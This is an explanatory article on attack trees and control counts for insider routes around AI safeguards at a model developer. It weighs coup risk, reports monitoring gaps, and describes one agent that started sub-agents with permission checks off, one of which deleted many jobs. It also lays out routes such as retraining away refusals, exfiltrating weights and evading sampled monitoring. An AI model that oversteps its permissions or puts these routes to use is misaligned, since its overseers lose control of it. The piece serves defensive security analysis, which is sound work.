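# Attack trees and privilege-path analysis of insider routes around AI safeguards

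## What the analysis is for and the ideas it rests on

Attack trees and privilege graphs are security engineering methods for working out how a person could reach a forbidden goal and what stands in the way. An attack tree splits the goal into steps, and those steps into smaller ones. A privilege graph shows which powers a person can gain by using the powers they already have. Analysts can apply both methods to a company that develops artificial intelligence, where the forbidden goal is for someone who works there to use the company's most capable model without refusals, filtering or monitoring.

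### Safeguards and the people behind them

A frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, normally reaches its users with several safeguards. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests (refusal training). It also runs filters, often smaller AI models called classifiers, that read requests and answers and block some of them. It limits who may use which version, and it monitors use, either as it happens or by reviewing stored records later.

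Refusal training changes the model itself. The other safeguards are software and procedures around the model, so each has an employee who set it up, an employee who can change its settings and a manager who can order the change. Customers encounter the safeguards as a fixed part of the product, but some staff work with them as part of their job, and a few occasionally have good reason to switch one off.

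An insider is a person, from contractor to chief executive, whose job gives them access or authority that outsiders lack. In *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk*, Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, describes the danger as the misuse of authorized access, so an insider may not need to break in anywhere. Apollo also extends the term to AI models working inside an institution. Counting controls by job requires only the older meaning, a human with a position.

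Guarding against insiders differs from guarding against outsiders. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* describes a common remedy in ordinary computing, in which a company gives employees a set of pre-specified actions known to be safe instead of letting them run any code they like on the machines that serve customers. These actions are usually enough for their work. The remedy is limited because someone has to write the list of safe actions, and someone can presumably change it.

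A case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows that the problem extends beyond senior staff. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company first deployed models with filters against biological-weapons requests in May 2025. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people used these platforms, producing around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but by Anthropic's own account, many of those vendors could not have screened out even the lesser grade of attacker in its scheme for chemical and biological threats. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the contractors did not have to defeat either safeguard.

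They probably still fell short of unrestricted use, which is sustained use of the frontier model with its refusals, filters and monitoring absent or not acting. The flag acted on filters and logs, which sit outside the model, so any refusals the models had learned in training presumably remained. Sustained use means that a person can keep returning to the model and use it for a long project. A single bad answer that gets past a filter is a common fault in the filter rather than unrestricted use.

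The shortest route around a model's safeguards is to use a version that never had them. A helpful-only model is one without the usual safety training or filters, which a developer keeps for testing and research. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, a tester learns little about how much it knows, so a developer who wants to measure the danger needs a version that doesn't refuse. Outside testers may need one too. *Model access for third parties* quotes a code for developers that provides for evaluation teams to get a helpful-only version, if one exists, while its signatories take account of the security risk of that access. Most of the safeguards that the public meets are irrelevant to people authorized to use such a model.

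### Why anyone would want the number

The most developed argument for caring about insider routes around AI safeguards is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that works on AI strategy. It starts from the premise that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers have to follow orders and civil servants have to carry out policy, so their reluctance is a check on anyone who tries to seize a state. AI systems that outperform top human experts could do this work instead, which would remove that check. The three researchers note that their argument concerns systems far more capable than those of early 2025.

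They name three things that would raise the risk of a coup. Leaders could make an AI workforce openly loyal to themselves. Someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. A few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. A count of controls applies most directly to this last risk, and the reasoning behind it has two stages.

Access first narrows to fewer companies as training costs rise, automated research lets the leader pull away, and governments may merge projects. It then narrows within the leading company. As models grow more dangerous, fewer employees get the full version, and once AI systems do the research, fewer employees need it. But the restrictions may not bind a chief executive, who could cite productivity or legal liability to demand unmonitored use, and employees would struggle to stop them. One person might then direct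 millions of copies of a system skilled in weapons design, hacking and political strategy, while nobody else has anything comparable. Forethought adds that this person could use the system to plant secret loyalties in its successors, so exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse.

Access to powerful models has begun to narrow. In June 2026, Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reported that Anthropic had started to withhold some of them, citing national security. In August, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reviewed the company's latest account of its own risks and noted a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model and reserved for internal use. Although neither fact points to ill intent, they mean that a company's best model may be available only to insiders. Safeguards on the public product don't protect against misuse of such a model.

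Forethought's answer includes a set of information-security measures, and it wants them to hold even against senior executives:

- Companies could do without a standing helpful-only model. They would fine-tune one (retrain it briefly for a purpose) for a particular evaluation, case by case, and perhaps delete it afterwards.
- They could monitor and log all fine-tuning, because further training can strip out what earlier training put in.
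- They could apply separation of duty, a rule that a sensitive task needs at least a set number of different people, and have several people review the code that goes into a model.
- Strong access controls would protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from tampering. A digital fingerprint of the finished model, stored in several safe places, would let people confirm later that nobody had altered it.

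A red team, whose job is to play the attacker, would then try, under realistic conditions, to get unauthorised access to a model without guardrails. The drawbacks of these measures are that reviews and approvals slow research down and logs can end up as evidence in court.

"Robust against senior executives" is a demanding standard, and checking it requires a method that can compare one job with another. A red team reports the ways in that it found. A board also needs to know whether the chief executive faces as many barriers as a junior engineer, or far fewer, and whether a recent reorganisation removed one, and it can use a control count to find out.

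The analysis can also inform risk reports. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months, covering security controls and deployment safeguards as well as the properties of the models. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the policy institute IAPS, proposes that a developer write such a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, with the indicators on insider threats going mainly to regulators in confidence. A count by role would fit there, and the confidentiality makes sense because a company shouldn't publish a list of the shortest ways around its safeguards.

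### Doubts about the coup argument

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures on the way to seizing power. It argues that some of them lie outside any one person's reach, such as a government's oversight or terms of service with technical enforcement, and that the others are harder to remove once they are established, well justified and easy to live with. It also thinks that many people who would take an easy opportunity would never set out to create one. That last claim is plausible but rests on a guess about character. Because a leader could remove controls, an analyst has to model the authority to abolish a control as well as the technical means of getting past it.

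The probabilities are too uncertain to rely on. In episode *46* of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, host Daniel Filan asked Davidson in August 2025 how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was. Davidson said 10% but called the figure "very made up". When he tried to rebuild it, he supposed two uncertain steps at about 40% each, which multiply to 16%, and then wondered whether he should go higher by adding the risk from company leaders to the risk from heads of state.

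Davidson also raised a technical hurdle. A military would run hundreds of specialised systems rather than give every weapon to one general-purpose model, and contractors and its own security staff would examine the designs. Keeping hidden control over all of them might be impossible. This is a reason to doubt that a company could stage a coup through secretly loyal weapons, but it matters less for a group that uses an unrestricted model for political strategy, which doesn't require transferring any hardware.

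Filan himself doubted that the head of an AI company would have a motive for a coup. Such a person already has a comfortable life, he argued, and even a one-in-twenty chance that the model has hidden aims would make handing it a country a terrible bet. Davidson replied that companies may well deploy their models widely despite that risk, so someone attempting a coup would add little to it. But he granted that a coup would require pushing the model into the military faster than rivals did, and that fear of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) would hold some people back.

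The two of them also found problems with one proposed safeguard, AI systems that follow the law. The law is often unclear, and some political changes that people now celebrate, such as the founding of the United States, began as illegal acts. Davidson accepted that a naive version of this safeguard could lock in too much.

Some readers who replied to the report online challenged its priorities. They argued that preventing human coups could do harm on balance if an AI takeover would be far worse than a human one and a human takeover would prevent it. One counter-argument is that a human usurper would have to trust the AI systems and could hardly use other people to supervise them, which makes an AI takeover easier. Audits and access controls also work against both dangers, so the conflict arises mostly with other measures. A more cynical worry was that politicians would take the warning as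 a reason to put their own allies in charge of AI companies. One reader asked why developers train helpful-only models at all, which is the question behind Forethought's case-by-case alternative.

These doubts affect how much a company should spend on insider controls, but they hardly reduce the value of knowing how many controls it has. A contractor with a grudge, or an engineer who sells access, could do serious damage with an unrestricted model even without planning a coup.

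### Two locks and two doors

One house has a single door with two locks, and another has two doors with one lock each.

An attack tree is a diagram with a goal at the top and branches below it joined by AND or OR. It descends from the fault trees of reliability engineering. The type of join determines how many barriers an attacker must beat. For example, if two houses each have two locks, a burglar might need to open both the upper and lower locks to enter the first house (AND), but only the front or the back lock to enter the second (OR).

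A network can show the same thing, with each point standing for what the burglar has achieved so far and each arrow for opening a lock. In the first house, one arrow leads from the street to a door with one lock open, and a second leads from there to the hall. In the second house, there are also two arrows, but each leads straight from the street to the hall.

If someone has a key to one lock, they have one lock left to beat in the first house and none in the second. The number of locks left depends on both the person and the house, so an analyst works it out separately for each role. A role is the set of permissions and powers that go with a job, whoever holds it.

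Suppose the first house also has a window with a simple latch. The burglar's best way in now has one barrier instead of two, and a third lock on the door would not change that. If the owner forgets the window, he will still count two. Overlooking a way in can make the count too high, which makes the house look more secure than it is, but it can never make the count too low.

The company's version uses three terms. A control is any technical or procedural barrier that a person must pass, switch off or evade to reach the goal, such as a filter, a required approval or a log that somebody reads. A route is one complete way for a role to reach unrestricted use, written as the set of controls it must defeat. The control count for a role is the fewest distinct controls it must defeat on any route, excluding those it already holds. A role holds a control if its existing access or authority lets it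 past. For example, if an engineer's route with the fewest controls requires defeating an approval and a log review, the engineer's count is two, while a manager who can grant that approval alone has a count of one.

The count ignores how strong each barrier is, and two weak barriers may keep out fewer people than one strong one. It can also mislead when barriers that look separate can be defeated together, as when one flag at Anthropic removed both the blocking and the logging. The analysis should therefore find, for each role in the company from contractor to chief executive, the smallest number of separate things that must fail before someone in that role can get around the safeguards.

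## Setting the goal, the roles and the list of controls

### Wording the goal

The number of barriers a person faces depends on their goal, so the analyst writes the goal down before drawing any diagram. "Unrestricted use" is only a starting point, because it doesn't specify how long the use must last. A usable goal specifies the model, which safeguards must be gone, how long the use lasts, where it happens and whether anyone notices.

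The goal should specify which versions of the model it covers, because developers keep several. According to IAPS's guide to risk reports, Anthropic had Mythos Preview in internal use for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and helpful-only snapshots of it existed during training. A goal that named only the announced model would miss those snapshots. IAPS's rule for deciding which internal systems need a report also works here, so the goal should cover any version that is more capable than everything the company has released, has fewer safety features, or comes from a training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out.

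The analyst also has to list each safeguard separately, because some can be absent while others remain. When Anthropic investigated incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, it said the models had run without the usual classifiers and monitoring but had kept their safety training.

Duration can decide whether an incident counts at all. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April 2026 and obtained an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. Mythos Preview was reachable with the key for about two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the goal is a week of access, the contractors had the chance to reach it. If the goal is a month, they did not.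 (The key did not necessarily remove refusals or filters, so the case bears only on duration.)

How long an insider needs access also affects whether monitoring is a barrier. The same blog reports that one of Anthropic's monitors read 0.2% of internal requests that show signs of tool use but come from outside the common coding agents. If the monitor picks requests independently, the chance that it reads at least one out of n is 1 − 0.998ⁿ. That is 0.2% for a single request and about 86% for 1,000, which a busy user might send in a month. Anthropic sampled some other traffic at only 0.02%, which gives a chance of about 18% over 1,000 requests. A monitor can also read a request without flagging it, and only about 50 cases a week went on to a human reviewer. Monitoring at these rates therefore barely hinders an insider who wants one answer, though it could well catch one who needs a month.

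Finally, the wording should specify whether use outside the company counts. Such use probably should count. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) explained that attackers who have the weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. They need only computing power and the model's architecture, which they might infer from the weights. RAND estimated that computing for models of that time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

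### An invented company

Suppose a company has one frontier model and one helpful-only version of it for testing. Its security staff define the attacker's goal as using either model for thirty days, on any computer, without refusals or filters and without monitoring leading anyone to stop the use. By this definition, monitoring has failed if it raises an alert but nobody acts on it for thirty days.

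The company has six controls:

| Control | What it does | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| c1: access list | Admits named people to the helpful-only model | Safety lead |
| c2: second signature | Prevents one person from releasing the weights alone | Security team |
| c3: approval of training jobs | Prevents staff from retraining a model on their own authority | Compute team |
| c4: review of serving configuration | Has another engineer check changes to the settings under which the model runs, including its filters | A second serving engineer |
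| c5: usage monitoring | Examines records of use and raises alerts | Security team |
| c6: limit on outbound data | Slows or blocks large transfers out of the company | Network team |

Real developers have similar arrangements. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists ten notable controls on its weights, including approval by a second employee and a cap on how fast data can leave sensitive environments. The cap helps because a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and is easier to notice.

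The attack tree will set out the company's four routes, but the helpful-only model alone is enough to show how the wording changes the answer. Compare an ordinary researcher with a red-team researcher who is already on the access list:

| Goal, by way of the helpful-only model | Ordinary researcher must defeat | Red-team researcher must defeat |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, noticed or not | c1 | Nothing |
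| Thirty days, without monitoring leading anyone to stop it | c1 and c5 | c5 |

With the looser goal, each person has one fewer control to beat. The red-team researcher's count falls to zero, which means the goal is too loose to separate misuse from ordinary work. The zero isn't alarming, since getting such answers is the researcher's job.

Loosening a goal can never raise the count, which is the size of the smallest set of controls whose defeat is enough to achieve the goal. Anyone who achieves the strict version has also achieved the loose one, so any set that suffices for the strict goal also suffices for the loose one. A company that wants a high count therefore has a reason to choose a strict goal. If the goal required a full year of use that leaves no trace in any record, controls that have little to do with AI, such as the checking of computing bills, would start to add to the count.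 A board that receives a count should also ask for the wording of the goal, and preferably for the count under a looser wording.

### Who can switch it off?

The table above names who operates each control, but someone else may be able to exempt people from the control or turn it off, and the control may depend on a system that a different team runs. In the invented company, the safety lead decides who belongs on the access list (c1), but the list is a group of accounts in the company's identity system, so that system's administrators can also edit it. The security team runs the monitoring (c5), and any engineer on the team can silence an alert.

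Written policy is the weakest evidence on these points because it describes what the company intended. An export of the actual permissions or a log of who changed a control's settings in the past year is better. The best evidence is a supervised test in which someone who supposedly can't switch the control off tries to. IAPS similarly considers arguments from access controls and monitoring strongest when a developer regularly validates them with adversarial tests. It wants penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) to include insiders who have help from a foreign intelligence service.

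Monitoring is an example of how far practice can differ from policy. In February 2026, for more than 90% of Anthropic's employees, a supervising model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands their coding agents produced. A small minority had opted out, for example because they worked with user data and needed privacy protections that the monitor could not yet provide. The monitor wasn't a control for them, so a single entry reading "usage monitoring: yes" would have given the wrong count of controls for some roles.

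By August, coverage had changed but still had gaps. ai.rud.is reports that an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor under automated review gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the incident because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this without a monitoring record. The company has since added blocks that would very likely have prevented the bypass. It also acknowledges that its monitoring can be disabled in simple ways, which it describes only in an unredacted version of the report. Early in 2026, a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found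 several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

Reviews by colleagues need the same scrutiny. Anthropic reported in February that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, but that research code reaches the main codebase less consistently. It also found that employees were bad at vetting the commands their coding agents asked to run. Almost every command was harmless, so people stopped looking closely and most users approved routine ones automatically. The review of serving configuration (c4) could decay in the same way. An analyst could ask how many changes the second engineer queried or rejected in the past year. If there were none out of several hundred, c4 may be little more than a formality.

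A lack of detected misuse does not by itself show that a control worked. After Anthropic discovered that its biological-weapons filters had not run on contractor traffic, it searched the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 that did not come from red-team work, and Anthropic saw no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This is reassuring about the contractors, but the filters could not have prevented misuse because they were not running on that traffic.

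Outsiders can rarely do this checking. In the February report, Anthropic redacted part of its description of the second approval, citing public safety. In August, it redacted caveats on six of its ten weight-security controls without identifying which six, according to the same blog. Companies also seldom publish penetration-test results, as IAPS notes, so an auditor who works only from public documents can see which controls a company lists but can rarely check whether they work.

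### Looking for missing controls

An analyst who lists controls from memory will probably forget some, but can check the list against published catalogues of attacks. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct means of attack, for stealing model weights. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. They interviewed 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats.

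In July 2026, RAND published a companion report on protecting a different asset, the techniques and know-how that make a developer's models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories. The experts consulted for the report rated two kinds of attack as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability: those that use human intelligence (people as sources) and those that exploit weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures. These ratings are a useful corrective to a list like c1 to c6, which mostly covers software and approvals.

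To use a catalogue, the analyst takes each vector and asks which control would stop it. If none would, the analyst has forgotten a control, the company lacks one, or the vector doesn't lead to the goal. Many vectors won't lead to the goal, because both catalogues deal with theft. RAND's 2024 report excludes the misuse of legitimate interfaces and attacks on a model's integrity, such as tampering. It is therefore closely relevant to the second signature and the outbound limit (c2 and c6) but of little use for the access list or the serving configuration (c1 and c4). The vectors in the 2026 catalogue are even further from the goal, because a person who steals a technique must still train a model with it. Neither catalogue replaces walking through the company's own systems.

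The RAND reports also sort defences into five security levels, each matched to attackers of a certain capability. The levels for insights add to those for weights, and a company may reasonably choose a different level for each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard levels 1 and 2 as little more than good ordinary practice. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, divided networks and a programme against insider threats. At levels 4 and 5, a company might need isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on its researchers' travel and communication. It may need a government's help with some of these.

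A security level indicates how capable an attacker the defences as a whole should withstand, so it can't replace a control count. In principle, a company could meet a demanding level and still have an administrator with a control count of one.

### Choosing the roles

IAPS gives a good first draft of the role list. It asks developers to report who can run the model, who can fine-tune it and who can obtain its weights, including those of retired models that are still highly capable. It also asks for the approximate number of employees and contractors in each of these tiers, and a separate figure for people who can use versions with reduced filters. The analyst then splits any tier whose members have different powers. Job titles are a poor guide because two people with the same title may have accumulated very different permissions.

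The number of people in a role doesn't change its control count, but it helps the analyst decide where to look first. AI agents that act with an employee's permissions don't need a separate role, but the analyst should then treat everything they can do as something the employee can do, including any actions that would be monitored if the employee took them directly but aren't when an agent does.

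The invented company analyses five roles:

| Role | Controls it holds | Other relevant powers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researcher | None | Uses the standard model and submits training jobs |
| Red-team researcher | c1 | Uses the helpful-only model for testing |
| Security engineer | c2 and c5 | Gives the second signature and can silence alerts |
| Identity administrator | None on paper | Creates accounts and assigns them to groups |
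| Chief executive | None on paper | Can instruct or replace the people who operate controls |

The qualifier "on paper" matters in the last two rows because either person might obtain a control that they don't yet hold. The identity administrator has no work reason to use the helpful-only model, and the chief executive may never have logged in to the serving system. The list of roles omits contractors and several of the people who operate the controls, such as the safety lead, so the lowest count among these five roles may not be the lowest in the company. A full analysis would add the missing roles, and Anthropic's two contractor incidents suggest that contractors should be among the first.

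### What developers say about insiders

A company may decide in advance that its security does not have to stop certain insiders. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards for models that could give meaningful help with the threats the company considers most serious, and it is partly meant to protect the model weights from theft. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that sophisticated insiders were outside the scope of ASL-3 and that stopping them would take security investments beyond those it had made.

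Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Another passage in the same report mentions sophisticated insiders and insiders with persistent access as if they were separate groups, so the boundary is a little unclear. The definition is based on role and has little to do with skill, which makes it easy to apply to the invented company. If training jobs run on machines that process the frontier model's weights, even an ordinary researcher who submits one could qualify.

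Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a foreign government. That month, Anthropic extended the footnote containing the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic fully rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and made four smaller updates by July, but according to ai.rud.is, sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in the August 2026 risk report. Anthropic added in that report that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar.

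Its recommendation to the industry is much more ambitious. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company recommends that developers protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and it names RAND's security level 4. OpenAI also sets a broad aim. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, as quoted by IAPS, requires safeguards to be robust to malicious actors "either internal or external". This aim doesn't establish how many safeguards a given employee would have to defeat.

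The analyst shouldn't choose which roles to include based on the scope of a security standard. People with access to the systems that process weights already hold some of the controls, so they are likely to have the lowest counts. If the invented company left them out because its standard did, its report would cover the employees it is least worried about.

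## Building the attack tree

### From fault trees to attack trees

Engineers used trees of this kind to analyse accidents long before anyone used them to analyse attacks. According to Bishop, Conboy and colleagues in *Insider Threat Identification by Process Analysis*, fault tree analysis dates from the 1960s, and NASA used it to work out how a space launch might fail. The engineer starts with a hazard, such as the wrong type of blood reaching a patient's bedside, and works backwards through the events that could cause it, joining them with AND or OR. The nuclear, chemical, car and health care industries later adopted the method.

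Security researchers then borrowed it. *A Manual for Attack Trees* (Sonderen, 2019) credits the first logic tree for security to a researcher named Weiss, who based "threat logic trees" on fault trees. The present name comes from *Attack Trees* (1999), a magazine article by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, whose main example is a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for a faulty installation, and any one of these is enough. But to overhear the combination, the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say it. Schneier marked each leaf (a node with nothing below it) as possible or impossible and worked upwards. An OR node is possible if at least one of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. In his invented example, the thief could get in two ways, by cutting the safe open or by bribing the owner.

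Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, an email encryption program. The tree contained many easier ways to read a message than breaking the encryption, yet people worried about the length of the encryption keys. Staff at an AI company could make a similar mistake by debating the accuracy of a filter that people with access to the helpful-only model never encounter.

### Drawing the company's tree

The root of the invented company's tree is the goal its security staff wrote down: thirty days of unrestricted use on any computer. The analyst asks what would be enough to achieve this and writes the answers underneath as sub-goals. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, a chapter of a textbook on threat modelling, suggests ready-made first splits, such as people, process and technology, or the stages of a product's life from design to disposal. The analyst splits the goal by place instead, because usage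 monitoring (c5) covers only the company's own machines.

On those machines, a person must defeat the monitoring and also get a version of the model without refusals or filters. They could get that version by getting past either the access list for the helpful-only model (c1) or the review of the serving configuration (c4), which sets the model version that answers a request and the filters that run. They could also retrain the model until it stops refusing, which requires defeating both the second signature on the release of weights (c2) and the approval of training jobs (c3).

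Anyone who wants to run a copy elsewhere has to defeat the second signature (c2) and the limit on outbound data (c6). Monitoring doesn't matter on this branch because the company has no records of what happens on someone else's computer.

As an outline, the tree looks like this:

- Thirty days of unrestricted use: any one of
  - Use a model on the company's machines: all of
    - Defeat usage monitoring (c5)
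    - Get a version without refusals or filters: any one of
      - Defeat the access list (c1)
      - Defeat the review of serving configuration (c4)
      - Retrain the model: all of
        - Defeat the second signature (c2)
        - Defeat the approval of training jobs (c3)
  - Run a copy elsewhere: all of
    - Defeat the second signature (c2)
    - Defeat the limit on outbound data (c6)

Every split needs the words "all of" or "any one of". Shostack shows an outline of an attack on voting equipment that omits them, so a reader can't tell whether the attacker needs both knowledge and inside access or only one of them. He advises drawing trees with only OR splits, which may be good enough for collecting threats but doesn't work for counting controls. In a pure OR tree, every leaf achieves the goal by itself, so no role could have a count above one.

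The analyst stops splitting when a leaf is one control with a known operator. "Get the weights out" needs further splitting because it involves two barriers, one operated by the security team and the other by the network team. An analyst who stopped there would count them as one. Splitting too far makes the count too high. For example, persuading a colleague to sign and getting the signature into the system are both parts of defeating c2, so they shouldn't be counted separately. Steps that no control obstructs, such as typing a request, don't appear in the tree. If nobody can name a control's operator, the leaf is unfinished and the analyst has to go back and ask.

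Most leaves in Schneier's attack trees are attacker actions, so a detailed tree is partly a set of instructions for an attack. A tree whose leaves are controls reveals less, but the company should still keep it confidential.

### From the tree to the routes

To get the routes, the analyst multiplies out the brackets as in school algebra, treating AND as multiplication and OR as addition. On one line, the tree is:

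c5 AND (c1 OR c4 OR (c2 AND c3)), OR (c2 AND c6)

Combining the c5 at the front with each of the three alternatives in the brackets gives three routes. The last part, c2 AND c6, is already a route.

| Route | What the person does |
|---|---|
| {c1, c5} | Gets access to the helpful-only model and uses it despite the monitoring |
| {c4, c5} | Changes what the company's servers run and uses the result despite the monitoring |
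| {c2, c3, c5} | Retrains the model and uses the result despite the monitoring |
| {c2, c6} | Copies the weights out and runs the model elsewhere |

These routes are the same for every role, but some roles can already pass some of the controls. The red-team researcher is on the access list, so they only have to defeat c5 on the first route.

In 2005, Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, gave this procedure a formal basis. They defined an attack as a multiset of leaf actions, which is a collection without any order in which the same item can occur more than once. A tree then stands for a set of attacks, and three rules determine which ones:

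- A leaf stands for a single attack that contains only that leaf.
- An OR node stands for all the attacks of all its children.
- For an AND node, take one attack from each child and merge them, and do this in every possible combination.

The company's first branch combines one way to defeat monitoring with three ways to get a suitable model, which gives 1 × 3 = 3 attacks. An AND with ten sub-goals and two options for each would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attacks, so analysts of large systems use software to expand the tree.

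Trees with different shapes can have the same meaning. A second analyst might start by asking whether the attacker needs the weights, and draw this tree:

(c5 AND (c1 OR c4)) OR (c2 AND (c6 OR (c3 AND c5)))

This tree expands to the same four routes. Mauw and Oostdijk showed that two kinds of rewriting are enough to turn any tree into any other with the same meaning. The first removes an intermediate level that offers no choice, and the second replaces a branch containing alternatives with a separate branch for each. Applying both repeatedly produces a flat tree with one branch per attack, and each set of attacks has only one such tree. Two analysts who have worked separately should therefore compare their lists of routes rather than their diagrams, which may differ for no important reason. A route that appears on only one list is either a mistake or something the other analyst missed.

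Using multisets can make the control count too high. Suppose the analyst draws the retraining route in more detail and includes monitoring twice, once while the training job runs and once while the person uses the new model. The attack becomes {c2, c3, c5, c5}, which has four items but only three distinct controls. Mauw and Oostdijk noted that ordinary sets, which list each item once, would also have worked. Any calculation on the tree would then have to satisfy an extra condition, that combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. Addition fails this condition because 1 + 1 is not 1. It is therefore unsafe to give each leaf a value of 1 and add upwards through the tree. The analyst should write out the routes as sets and count their members. (If different teams with different systems monitored training and use, these would be two controls and would need two names.)

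The definition also leaves out the order of the steps. Someone has to release the weights before anyone can copy them out, but {c2, c6} doesn't record this. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019), a survey of formal work on attack trees, describes later versions that add a third kind of join for steps that must happen in sequence. Counting controls doesn't require this join, because the count is the same in any order, but a security team needs it to work out how much time it would have to react between two steps.

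### Removing routes that add nothing

Suppose a reviewer proposes a fifth route, {c1, c4, c5}, in which someone gets past the access list, changes the serving configuration and evades the monitoring. This would work, but c4 is unnecessary because {c1, c5} already suffices.

Under Mauw and Oostdijk's definition, the longer route would remain on the list as a separate attack. To remove it, the analyst has to use the other common interpretation that Wideł and colleagues describe, which treats a tree as a Boolean function. Each control is either defeated or not, and the function is true if the defeated controls are enough to reach the goal. By the Boolean rule of absorption, "A or (A and B)" is equivalent to A. If A is "c1 and c5" and B is c4, this rule removes the longer route.

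The routes left after absorption are the minimal attack sets, which fault-tree texts call minimal cut sets. Defeating all the controls in any one set is enough to achieve the goal, and none of them can be left out. All four of the company's routes are minimal. For example, removing c3 from the retraining route leaves {c2, c5}, and defeating only those two controls doesn't achieve the goal.

Absorption can't change any role's control count, because the longer route contains every control on the shorter one, even after the analyst crosses out the controls that the role already holds. The analyst should still keep a record of the proposal. Shostack recommends marking ruled-out nodes instead of deleting them, so that others can see that someone considered them. The record may also help if the company changes its controls. If it rearranged its systems so that an attacker had to both get past the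 access list and change the serving configuration, {c1, c5} and {c4, c5} would stop working, and {c1, c4, c5} would become a minimal attack set.

### Cutting the tree down to one user

Also in 2005, Ray and Poolsapassit made an early attempt to fit an attack tree to individual insiders, in *Using Attack Trees to Identify Malicious Attacks from Authorized Insiders*. They built on a monitoring scheme in which users describe what they intend to do before they log in. Software turns the description into a plan, a list of entries that each name a user, an action, an object such as a file or printer, and a period of time. It then raises an alarm if the user strays too far from the plan. Ray and Poolsapassit saw that a user could follow the plan exactly and still carry out an attack made up of permitted operations.

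They compare the user's plan with an attack tree. For each step in the tree, they list the operations it requires and check whether the plan includes all of them. The plan must cover every branch at an AND node, but only one at an OR node. A first algorithm removes the steps that the plan doesn't cover. A second removes steps that the plan covers but the user can never reach because an earlier step is missing. For example, a plan may allow a remote login but not the operation that would make the login useful for an attack.

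The remaining tree shows how this user could attack the system with the job's privileges. Ray and Poolsapassit call it a "minimal cut", although it is a pruned tree and largely unrelated to minimal cut sets or the minimum cut of a network. If nothing remains, they conclude that the user's current job poses no threat as long as the user keeps to the plan.

The system then tracks how far the user has moved through the pruned tree. In the worked example, the goal requires two sub-goals. The user has completed two of the three steps towards the first sub-goal and one of the five towards the second. Two more steps lead from the sub-goals to the goal, so the user has completed three steps out of ten. The researchers call this fraction the probability of an attack, but it measures progress. Someone whose ordinary work includes three of the steps may be no more likely than a colleague to take the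 other seven.

Ray and Poolsapassit acknowledged that the figure can never fall, even after an administrator has dealt with the danger. They had not yet built a prototype or run simulations, so they had no evidence about how often the alarms would be right. The method assumes that someone can list the possible attacks in advance, and it leaves out attacks that rely on information or resources outside the computer system. Separate trees for each user miss attacks that two people carry out together, so they advised also keeping the full tree wherever collusion is plausible.

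For the invented company, this kind of pruning would remove too much. The red-team researcher has permission to pass c1 but not c5, so pruning would remove the route {c1, c5}. It would also remove the other three routes, and the researcher would look harmless despite being one control away from the goal. To find a control count, the analyst keeps every route and crosses out only the controls that the role holds. If any route remains after pruning, the count is zero, meaning the person can reach the goal without exceeding their authority.

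The declared plan is still useful because permissions rarely specify a purpose or an end date. The red-team researcher may have permission to use the helpful-only model at any time, but a plan for a two-day test would not cover thirty days of use.

### Deriving the tree from a model of the work

In 2014, Bishop and colleagues used software to build the tree for how Yolo County, California, counts votes. They interviewed election officials, watched elections and read documents such as poll worker training materials. They then wrote a model of the process, reviewed it with the officials and revised it until it had enough detail.

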